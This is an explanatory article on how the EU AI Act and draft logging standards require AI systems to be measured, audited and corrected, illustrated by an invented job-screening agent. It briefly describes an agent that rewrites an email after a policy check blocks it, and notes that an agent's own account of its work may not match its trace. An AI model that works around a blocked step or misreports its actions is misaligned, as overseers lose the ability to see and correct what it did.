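# What AI rules require to be measured, audited and corrected, and how far runtime monitoring and logging can deliver it

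## What do measurable, auditable and correctable mean for an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a university place. Governments and standards bodies have responded with rules on how organisations must build and run such systems. The rules vary considerably in detail and legal force, but most include some version of three requirements: someone must be able to measure how the system behaves, others must be able to check how it worked, and people must be able to stop it and correct its mistakes.

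*Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, an article on government purchasing rules for AI, starts from the point that a requirement gives no effective protection if nobody can check whether it is met. Some checks can be done before release, on test data. But tests cannot cover everything that real users and data will bring, so many rules also call for runtime measurement (measuring a system's behaviour while it is in use) and logs (stored records of events in the system).

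### An agent that screens job applications

An invented case helps to pin the terms down. An employer receives 12,000 job applications a month, about 400 a day, and an AI agent does the first sift. An agent is software in which a language model chooses the next step and acts through other programs. This one reads each CV, queries a database, ranks the candidates and sends emails. In one month it produces these results:

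| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Recommended for interview | 1,800 | 1,440 | 3,240 |
| Not recommended | 4,200 | 4,560 | 8,760 |
| Share recommended | 30% | 24% | 27% |

If the employer bought the agent from a software company, at least three organisations contributed to that table. Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, defines their roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Here the software company is the provider of the agent and the employer is the deployer. The software company licenses the language model from another firm, so it is also a "downstream provider", one that integrates an AI model into its own system. The firm that licenses out the model knows most about it,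 the software company wrote the database query, and of the three, only the employer knows whom it finally hired.

### What it takes to measure something

A property is measurable when it has a metric, meaning a fixed rule that turns observations into a number, and when somebody can collect those observations. The share of applicants recommended is an easy metric because it needs only two counts, the number of applicants and the number recommended.

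Determining whether the agent recommended the right people is much harder. The draft logging standard discussed below defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or observed value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one, so finding errors requires a correct answer to compare with, usually called ground truth. For some of the agent's work, this is quick to get. Anyone can open a CV and check whether the agent read the graduation year correctly. For the ranking, ground truth comes late or not at all. The employer may learn after a year how well the people it hired are doing, but it doesn't learn how the 8,760 applicants who never got an interview would have done.

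In practice, people therefore measure proxies, and even an accurately measured proxy may not capture the property someone claims to assess. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for use in AI audits, lists this problem under "measurement validity", separately from the accuracy of outputs. For example, if the agent scores "communication skills" by the polish of a cover letter, it may score polish perfectly and still misjudge the applicant's communication skills.

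The table has a similar limit. If the agent had recommended women at the same rate as men, it would have recommended 1,800 of them, 360 more than it did. That difference is a reason to look for a fault, but it does not establish that there is one, since the two groups may have applied for different posts or had different qualifications. It also does not identify which of the 4,560 women who were not recommended, if any, were wronged. Without the count, however, the employer would have no reason to look, because a recruiter who sees a few dozen applications a day will not notice a gap of six percentage points.

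### What it takes to check

Most of the vocabulary here comes from two unfinished standards. The first, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is a draft on AI system logging from two international standards bodies. The second, prEN 18229-1, is the logging part of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, which the European standards committee CEN sent out for comment in May 2026. The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the first had reached its final draft by June and the second the enquiry stage. Neither draft yet gives those who follow it a presumption that they meet the corresponding requirements of EU law. A harmonised standard, which is one that a European standards body has adopted at the European Commission's request, gives that presumption once the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

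In ISO/IEC's draft, a log consists of entries that store information on AI system events. An entry can include the time, the component that produced it, the type of event and the content itself, such as the input CV or the output score. A trace links the entries of one run, from request to final action. For one applicant, it might link the model call that summarised the CV, the database query, the ranking and the email.

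The same draft defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively against stated criteria. The audit can be done by the organisation itself (first-party), by a customer or other interested party (second-party), or by an independent body such as a certifier or government agency (third-party). Auditability is the ability to collect the necessary evidence and make it available. A bad system can therefore still be auditable, and an auditor needs criteria as well as good records to conduct an audit.

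*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from explainability and from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system. According to the paper, an independent party can assess a system against standards even if its inner workings can't be explained, though explanations help. An auditor can use the records to establish which CV the language model received, what it looked up and whom it emailed, even if nobody can say why it preferred one CV to another.

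Some definitions of auditability are stricter than ISO/IEC's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. This requires evidence good enough for that purpose, whereas ISO/IEC's definition is about collecting evidence and handing it over.

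CEN's draft defines traceability generally as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. For Article 12, the AI Act's article on logs, a note narrows this to the ability to reconstruct, from automatic logs, a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system ran in conformity with the version on the market and within its intended purpose. Records that meet this standard may not tell a rejected candidate what happened to her application.

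A log can record an agent's action and still lack a field needed to work out what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. In the hiring example, suppose the database returns nothing when a candidate's work history is under a former surname, and the agent treats the empty result as a lack of experience. If more women than men have changed their names, the fault will mostly affect women. The monthly count would reveal the gap between men and women but not the surname problem. To find that, an engineer would have to read the traces of rejected candidates and see that the queries came back empty, which a log of the calls alone would not show.

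CEN's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, such as an approval that a recruiter should have given but didn't. Ordinary logs, however, record only what happened. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of how completely a log covers a run cannot by itself distinguish a step that never happened from one that happened but wasn't recorded. They suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open.

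Designers also cannot list every useful field in advance. According to ISO/IEC's logging draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

### What it takes to put right

No major law, standard or framework uses the word "correctability". It covers several duties that usually appear separately: to intervene in a running system, to take corrective action on a faulty one, to withdraw it, and to give a remedy to the people it has affected.

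The closest single passage is in the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, the AI principles of an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under them, there should be mechanisms so that people can have a harmful system "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed", and those adversely affected should get information that lets them challenge an output. EU law spreads the same ground over several provisions, of which the two in the AI Act will apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027:

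- **Intervention.** The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system (one in a use, such as hiring, for which the Act sets detailed requirements) while it is in use. The article's fourth paragraph, which the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, extends to reversing an output and to halting the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure.
- **Corrective action and withdrawal.** Under the EU AI Act's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Withdrawal has a narrow meaning. It keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, whereas a recall aims to get it back from deployers or put it out of use. Withdrawing the hiring agent would not, on its own, switch off the employer's copy.
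- **Remedy.** Part of this lies in other law, which is already in force. PANELFIT, a set of European data protection guidelines, notes that people can demand the rectification of inaccurate personal data about them.

Researchers use other terms for parts of this. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) concerns whether a person or another outside agent can regain or share control. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, rates arrangements for "corrigibility", meaning an outside authority's power to correct, modify or halt a system. It separately scores the right of affected people to contest decisions. The separation is sensible because shutting a system down does not by itself help the people it has already turned away.

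ISO/IEC's logging draft defines monitoring as the ongoing observation and assessment of a system's behaviour, outputs and context, by automated tools or people, to detect relevant events. Engineers use "control" to mean monitoring plus a response: the controller compares the output with the expected output and takes corrective action when they differ. This works well when someone can write down the expected output. For example, a monitor, meaning a program or person that watches the running system, can enforce the rule "No interview invitation leaves without a recruiter's approval" before the email is sent. Control in this strict sense doesn't work for the ranking of a particular applicant, because there is no expected output to compare it with.

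Some forms of correction depend less than others on a system being measurable and auditable. The employer can turn the agent off without understanding it, and a complaint from one candidate can reveal a fault that no metric caught. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026), one of the few papers to use "correctability", therefore seems too strong in claiming that an opaque system cannot be corrected because nobody can diagnose its failures. Repair and remedy depend much more on the other two properties. With the database answers in the log, the employer can search for every empty result, fix the query and screen those people again. Without those answers, it must reconsider all 8,760 rejections or leave some wronged candidates rejected. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, similarly judges progress in its field by whether people can trace a fault to every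 decision it affected.

A fault can be hard to fix even after it has been correctly diagnosed. Monitoring is relatively easy once somebody has specified a metric, but *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* lists correcting models after deployment among the problems that need more research, especially for systems with many interacting parts. In the example, fixing a bad query means changing a few lines of code, but a preference in the language model is harder to correct, and the software company does not own the model.

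### Three kinds of claim

People who say that an AI system "complies" may be making quite different claims, and the evidence for one is often useless for another.

Some claims concern a single event, such as the claim that a recruiter approved an email to a candidate before it went out. The evidence for such a claim is a trace that contains the right fields. For machine-checkable rules, Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts, which are comply, violate and undecidable. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the rule is undecidable however many events the log holds. A log with no approval field, for example, cannot show whether the recruiter approved the email. The trace also needs to include the surrounding steps. In one of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second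 attempt. A log of the final email alone would look the same as the log of a run in which nothing was blocked. The agent's own account is no substitute for the trace, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* recommends treating such an account as a claim to test.

Other claims concern a rate over many events, such as "the agent recommends men and women equally often". A single trace is almost no evidence for such a claim. Checking it requires a full count or a random sample, the sex of each applicant, and enough cases. Suppose that on a day with 200 men and 200 women, the agent recommends 60 men and 48 women, the same 30% and 24% as in the table. If the agent treated both groups alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide on about 18 days in 100. Over the full month, with 6,000 in each group, chance would almost never produce such a gap. An audit of a rate therefore reports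 its result with a margin of error. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes success as auditors quantifying the uncertainty about a criterion and developers using the result when they next update the model.

An ordinary logging system can provide one of the two kinds of evidence without the other. ISO/IEC's draft allows for conditional logging, which records an entry only when a condition is met, such as a value crossing a threshold. Such a log may hold everything about the 50 runs that set off an alarm, but it cannot be used to calculate a rate because it omits the other 11,950. A dashboard of monthly totals gives the rate but lacks the individual records needed to answer a candidate.

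Other claims concern an organisation's procedures, such as that the employer reviews the agent's results every month and that a named person has the authority to switch it off. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements of this type for establishing, maintaining and improving an AI management system. The agent's own logs provide little evidence for such claims. An auditor would ask for the minutes of the last review, interview the person with the authority, and find out who holds it when that person is away.

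## What does the EU AI Act require?

Most of the detailed duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. These are either AI systems in products that have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, or systems that serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as filtering job applications. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties in July 2026 and rewrote a few. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes in the text of the Act.

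Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems from these duties, including those that only perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. An agent that evaluates candidates from their personal data and ranks them almost certainly profiles them, so the software company is very unlikely to qualify, even if a first sift of CVs counts as preparatory. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system.

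The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on this classification. It published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. The target for the final version is the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The guidelines will not be binding, and they don't cover the requirements or the obligations of providers and deployers. Separate guidelines on those are to follow, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

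### Measurement: Articles 9, 15 and 72

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life and to test the AI system before release. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The Act doesn't specify these metrics or thresholds, so the provider must decide what to measure and what result to accept before it sees any results.

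This leaves the company a lot of room. Suppose it decides in advance that the gap between the recommendation rates of men and women must be no more than eight percentage points, with 95% confidence. It then tests the agent on 6,000 men and 6,000 women and gets the rates from the example, 30% and 24%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4.4 to 7.6 points, so the agent passes. With a threshold of five points it would fail. And if the company had tested only 200 men and 200 women and found the same two rates, the interval would run from roughly minus 3 to plus 15 points, and the agent would fail even the eight-point threshold. Article 9 doesn't rule out any of these designs, as long as the company can defend its choice as appropriate. (Passing would not settle whether the agent discriminates unlawfully, which is a matter for equality law.)

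Article 15 similarly requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum figure and requires the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

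If the software company declared that the agent reads graduation years correctly in 98% of CVs, the agent could misread 240 of the 12,000 CVs each month and still perform as declared. Article 15 does not specify whether 98% is good enough, or what an accuracy figure for the ranking would mean when nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done. Providers will probably declare precise figures for the parts of a system that are easy to score and much vaguer ones for the parts that decide people's chances.

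The provider of a hiring system also assesses its own compliance. Before release, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, as a recital in the European Union's amending regulation confirms. The company that makes the hiring software therefore chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results, and an authority might not review any of this until something has gone wrong.

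Articles 9 and 15 have some bearing on a system in use. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, so an agent that met its declared accuracy in 2028 but fell below it in 2029, perhaps because applicants had started to write their CVs differently, would no longer conform. But it is Article 72 that calls for runtime measurement. It requires the provider to set up post-market monitoring that actively and systematically collects, documents and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements, and the results feed back into the risk management required by Article 9.

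Article 72 doesn't name any metric, sample size or reporting interval. It is also vague about where the data come from, since they "may be provided by deployers". Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system based on the provider's instructions and to inform the provider "where relevant". In the example, the software company may not know the applicants' sex or whom the employer hired. If the company doesn't ask for monthly counts in its instructions or its contract, it may never see the six-point gap.

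Some measurements also need sensitive data. EU data protection law tightly limits the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex. Article 4a, which the amending regulation inserted, allows deployers of high-risk systems to process these categories exceptionally, where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, but does not require them to. Among other conditions, the deployer must not share the data with any other party and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. So the employer could work out recommendation rates by ethnic origin, but it could not send the underlying records to the software company. It could presumably send totals, but these would not allow an engineer to trace a fault.

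Providers will get less direction on monitoring than under the original Act, which required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of mandatory elements, by 2 February 2026. The amending regulation removed that power. The Commission must now publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, and recital 41 describes the template as voluntary. The stated reason is to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. That seems fair for a small company with one product, but two vendors of hiring agents can then monitor quite different things, and an authority may have no way to compare the two.

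### Records: Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26

The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page is short. A high-risk system must technically allow for the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logging must be able to capture events that are relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification (broadly, an unplanned change after release that affects its compliance or changes its intended purpose)
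- the provider's post-market monitoring
- the deployer's own monitoring of the system in operation

For most systems, Article 12 requires nothing more. It doesn't list the fields to record, specify a file format or prohibit tampering. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but it doesn't mention logs and wouldn't stop a provider or an employer from editing its own logs. The draft technical standards are supposed to fill in much of this detail.

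There is a decent argument that Article 12 should have exposed the surname fault. An empty database answer that makes an experienced candidate look inexperienced is relevant to spotting a risk to fundamental rights, so the system should be able to record it. But the software company has to see the need to log such answers before anyone knows about the fault. A company that logged each database call without the answer could plausibly claim to have complied.

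The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Here the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data for which the search found a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Because the list covers input data only for searches that found a match, an auditor could use a log with only these items to look for false matches, but not to count the people the system should have matched and didn't.

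Article 12 covers only what the system can record. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. At 12,000 applications a month, six months of logs cover about 72,000 applications. Article 18 also requires providers to keep the technical documentation, quality management documents and declaration of conformity available for ten years after the system goes on the market.

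Six months is short for a hiring system, because performance reviews come only after about a year. If the employer deletes its January 2028 logs as soon as it is allowed to, they are gone by August, and nobody can compare the following January's reviews with what the agent wrote about the same people. The phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" gives an authority grounds to expect longer retention, but it doesn't specify how much longer, and data protection law gives the employer a reason to delete applicants' data early.

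The articles cover only logs "under their control", so the employer may have almost nothing to keep if the agent runs on the software company's servers. The firm that supplies the language model is neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent, so neither article covers its records of the model calls. The software company has to log those calls itself or secure access to the supplier's records through the written agreement that Article 25 requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers.

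### Correction: Articles 14, 20, 73 and 79

Article 14 mainly governs how the provider designs the system. The provider must build in the means to override an output and stop the system, and must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. There is no minimum number of reviewers and no deadline for noticing a fault, so an employer with a single recruiter for 400 applications a day is not clearly in breach. The rule is again stricter for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

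The other articles apply once somebody suspects a problem. Suppose that on 1 March 2028 the employer's analyst finds the empty database answers. If the employer has reason to think that normal use of the agent puts applicants' rights at risk, it must suspend the agent and, without undue delay, inform the software company (or the distributor) and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

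The software company then has duties under two articles at once. Under Article 20 it must take corrective action immediately and inform its other customers. If the system presents a risk, the company must also investigate the causes together with the employer that reported it. Article 73 applies if there has been a "serious incident". The deadlines for reporting one to the authority depend on the harm:

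| Type of incident | Latest report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are maximum time limits. In the general case, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

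For hiring, the relevant serious incident is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which includes the ban on sex discrimination. The monthly gap of six points would probably not trigger the reporting deadline, because the gap alone doesn't establish a breach. The surname fault probably would, and the report would then be due by 16 March. If the company had sold the same agent to employers in several member states, the fault might count as a widespread infringement, with a deadline of 3 March. It is less clear whose knowledge counts. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, which leaves room for argument when an employer waits a week to share its findings.

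The European Commission was due to issue guidance on serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). Comments were open until 7 November, and the final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*).

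Article 20 requires the company to fix the fault immediately, but Article 73 forbids it to alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. The sensible course is to tell the authority, save a copy of the faulty version with its logs, and then repair the query. A company that patches its software several times a day could easily break the Article 73 rule accidentally.

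Article 79 covers cases where the company doesn't act on its own. An authority with sufficient reason to believe that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the authority finds a breach, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period, normally no longer than 15 working days. If the company fails to comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system. In the example, a national authority would do this. If one company had built both the language model and the agent, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, would do it instead under the rewritten Article 75.

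Article 20 obliges the software company to repair the agent, but no article obliges the employer to screen the rejected women again. They can complain to the authority under Article 85, and they have a right under Article 86 to an explanation from the employer of the agent's role in the decision. They must use equality law or data protection law to seek a new decision or compensation.

In the example, then, the duties divide as follows:

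| | Software company (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Test the agent against thresholds set beforehand; declare its accuracy; monitor it in use (Arts 9, 15, 72) | Monitor the agent according to the instructions; inform the provider where relevant; see that the input data it controls are relevant and representative (Art. 26) |
| Records | Build in logging; keep logs under its control for at least six months and documentation for ten years (Arts 12, 18, 19) | Keep logs under its control for at least six months (Art. 26) |
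| Oversight | Build in the means to override and stop the agent (Art. 14) | Assign competent people with the authority to do so (Art. 26) |
| Faults | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the agent; report serious incidents (Arts 20, 73) | Suspend use if there is a risk; alert the provider and the authority (Art. 26) |

Under Article 25, a deployer such as the employer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. If the employer reworked the hiring agent to pick staff for redundancy, it would probably take on those duties, because it would have changed the intended purpose that the software company assessed.

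### When the duties start

The EU AI Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The amended Article 113 sets the dates for high-risk systems. Annex III systems have until 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the delay is due to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, but the new dates apply whether or not these are ready.

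The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These contain the classification rule in Article 6, the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the obligations of providers and deployers, including Articles 18 to 20 and 26. Articles 72, 73 and 79 are in Chapter IX, so they keep the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page also gives. On a literal reading, providers have had to monitor their high-risk systems and report serious incidents since then.

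These articles have very little practical effect yet, because they apply to high-risk systems and the rule that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The monitoring under Article 72 is meant to establish continued compliance with requirements that are not yet in force either. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. The exemption does not extend to the Act's outright prohibitions or to systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. Every hiring agent on sale to private employers in December 2026 falls under this exemption. Because the delay does not cover Chapter IX, the literal reading that these articles already apply can't be ruled out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. But an authority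 that tried to penalise a hiring vendor today for failing to report an incident would have a weak case.

Article 111 will also matter long after 2027. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. If the software company releases its agent in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design to new employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. It is hard to say how long the exemption lasts for software built on a language model, since vendors often replace the underlying model. The original Act's recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification, but the definition of that term depends on what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment, which an exempt system never had.

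### Fines

Article 99 caps fines for breaching the main provider and deployer duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. The cap for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Member states write the detailed penalty rules and can include warnings and other non-monetary measures.

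For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures, and the amending regulation extended this to "small mid-caps", the next size up. If the software company has 400 staff and a turnover of €120 million, its maximum fine falls from €15 million to €3.6 million. The amending regulation also allowed fines for breaches of Article 25's rule on written agreements with suppliers. This could matter more for correction than the change in maximum fines, because the software company can't repair a fault inside the language model without help from the firm that owns it.

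### From articles to checks

The Act fixes few details, so its duties have to be turned into specific checks that an assessor can carry out. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more thorough attempts to do this. It groups the duties under eleven broad requirements, splits these into 48 smaller ones, and attaches 66 checks, drawing on standards, audit manuals and research papers where the law gives no detail. Each check is either a control, which examines whether an organisation has a process or document in place, or a test, which examines how the system or its data behave.

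Of the 66 checks, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. The tests include looking for drift in the data, attacking the system to find weaknesses, and verifying that the provider applies fairness metrics across protected groups. Like the Act, the tests set no pass mark. An assessor could tick the fairness check for the hiring agent whether the gap between men and women was zero points or six, as long as someone had calculated it. The mapping therefore helps an assessor establish that measurement took place, but is little help in judging whether the result was acceptable.

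The team tried the mapping on a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicle networks, which the truck maker Scania was testing. Many of the entries describe what engineers should do ("Provide a datasheet", "Define retention periods") rather than what they found, so the case shows how to fill in the mapping but does not show that the system complied. Vehicles are also an awkward choice because the Act leaves their high-risk requirements to sector-specific law, so most of the articles in the mapping would not apply directly to a safety component in a truck.

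Some of the article references in Buscemi and colleagues' paper don't match the law. They place the retention of automatic logs under Article 18, which is the ten-year rule for documentation, instead of Article 19. They list post-market monitoring and incident reporting under Article 9, but those duties are in Articles 72 and 73, and Article 9 only uses the monitoring data. Their retention check requires a policy on keeping and deleting records but doesn't mention the six-month minimum. These problems are easy to correct, and the checks are still usable.

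The mapping also mixes legal duties with good practice, which is a harder problem for anyone using it. Under human oversight, for instance, it includes checks that users can consent to the AI or switch it off, but Article 14 gives job applicants no right to opt out. It also includes a requirement for "tamper-evident" logs, which show any later alteration. That requirement comes from an audit manual by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, and from ISO/IEC 42001. It is good advice, but an assessor could not cite Article 12 as grounds for failing the software company if it lacked such logs.

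## What must be logged under the draft technical standards?

Two draft standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 of the AI Act leaves out. They are fairly specific about matters such as timestamps and documentation, but they largely leave the most important decision, which events to log, to the provider and its risk assessment.

### How the two drafts fit together

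ISO/IEC 24970 is a general specification for AI logging that organisations can use under any country's law, and prEN 18229-1 links it to Article 12 of the Act. Smith attributes this division to the 1991 Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN avoid developing the same standard in parallel. ISO does the technical groundwork, and CEN adds what European law needs, including an annex that maps the standard onto the Act. The presumption of conformity depends on this mapping.

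The clause on recording events in ISO/IEC's draft covers situations in which a system may present a risk, and the monitoring of the system as a product or service. The corresponding clause in CEN's draft adds situations that may lead to a substantial modification, monitoring by deployers, and remote biometric identification.

To follow CEN's draft, a provider also needs three other documents, because some or all of their content counts as part of the draft's requirements. These are ISO/IEC 24970, the quality management standard EN 18286, and the risk management draft prEN 18228. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went out for comment in May 2026. The logging rules use its definitions of harm and hazard, so a change to those definitions could change what a provider has to log.

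Of these four documents, only EN 18286 is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard supporting the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. But it covers quality management, so a provider that follows it must still show by other means that its logs satisfy Article 12.

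Neither logging standard appears to have reached that stage. The enquiry on CEN's draft closed on 27 July 2026. The German project page for the ISO/IEC standard uses the number "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests publication this year, but it still lists the German version as a project. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still describes the international text as a final draft.

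The timetable is tight. A standards catalogue forecasts that CEN's logging standard will be published on 30 May 2027 and the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 two weeks later. EN 18286 took about eleven weeks from announcement to citation. At the same pace, the logging standard would gain legal effect in mid-August 2027, three and a half months before the duties for hiring systems begin. The draft reached the enquiry stage more than fifteen months late, so a further delay of four months would not be surprising, and the standard would then take effect after those duties begin.

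Standards bodies also sell these drafts, and the free samples are incomplete. The sample of ISO/IEC 24970 stops in clause 6.2, on traceability, and the sample of prEN 18229-1 stops in the first row of a table in clause 5.2.2. For the rest, the public has the contents pages and, for ISO/IEC 24970, a summary by the German electrotechnical association VDE. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

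### What ISO/IEC 24970 asks for

The public text of ISO/IEC 24970 dates from November 2025, and the final draft may differ in detail. In this text, as in other standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "can" only a possibility.

As described, a log entry "can" include a severity label as well as the time, source, event type and content. In the hiring example, one entry might record that at 10:14:07 on 3 January 2028 the database connector searched for a candidate's work history under her current surname and got no records back, with the severity "information". An entry that left out the search result would fit the description equally well.

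ISO/IEC's draft requires log entries to be linked into a trace only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. It's hard to see how a provider could argue that links are unnecessary for an agent that makes several calls before it rejects someone, but the conditions leave providers of simpler software more room to omit them.

Entries about events "should" carry a timestamp, and its precision must suit the type of event. Suppose the employer requires a recruiter to approve each invitation before it goes out. If the log records times only to the second, and both the approval and the email are stamped 10:14:07, the times don't show which came first. The draft also recommends that entries appear in the order in which the events happened, where feasible, which would show the sequence if both entries are in the same log. If the approval tool and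 the email server keep separate logs and one clock runs two seconds fast, the combined record could show a breach that never occurred or hide one that did.

Clause 7 of ISO/IEC's draft sets out what should trigger a log entry. Its text isn't in the free sample, but the draft's contents page lists three kinds of trigger. Triggers from operation include software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, users' requests and the outcomes of those requests. Triggers from automated monitoring include adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the domain the system was built for, and model drift. The third kind is human oversight, which VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains as interventions by users or operators.

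The surname fault would not set off most of these triggers. The database query ran properly, so there was no software error, and the CV was ordinary, so it was not an outlier. If somebody had built a bias monitor and given it the applicants' sex, it might flag the gap between men and women at the end of the month, but not the fault itself.

Clause 8, on the information to log, seems to have the same gap. In VDE's summary, it mostly covers errors: the error code, message, severity and impact, then the retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery steps that followed. These fields would help an engineer investigate a database crash, but they are little help when the database promptly returns nothing and the agent carries on. Clause 6.1 does list the "acquisition and utilization of stored or external data" as a source of information to log, which would cover the lookup, but it again uses the verb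 "can".

ISO/IEC's draft is stricter about documentation. Where each item applies, the provider must explain and justify the criteria it used to decide which events were relevant and should be logged. It must also recommend how often to monitor, specify the structure of the log data, and justify the precision of its timestamps and any limits due to storage or privacy. An auditor who finds that the agent logs database calls but not the responses can therefore ask for the written reason. If there is none, the provider would be in breach of the documentation clause, which is easier to prove than a bad choice of events.

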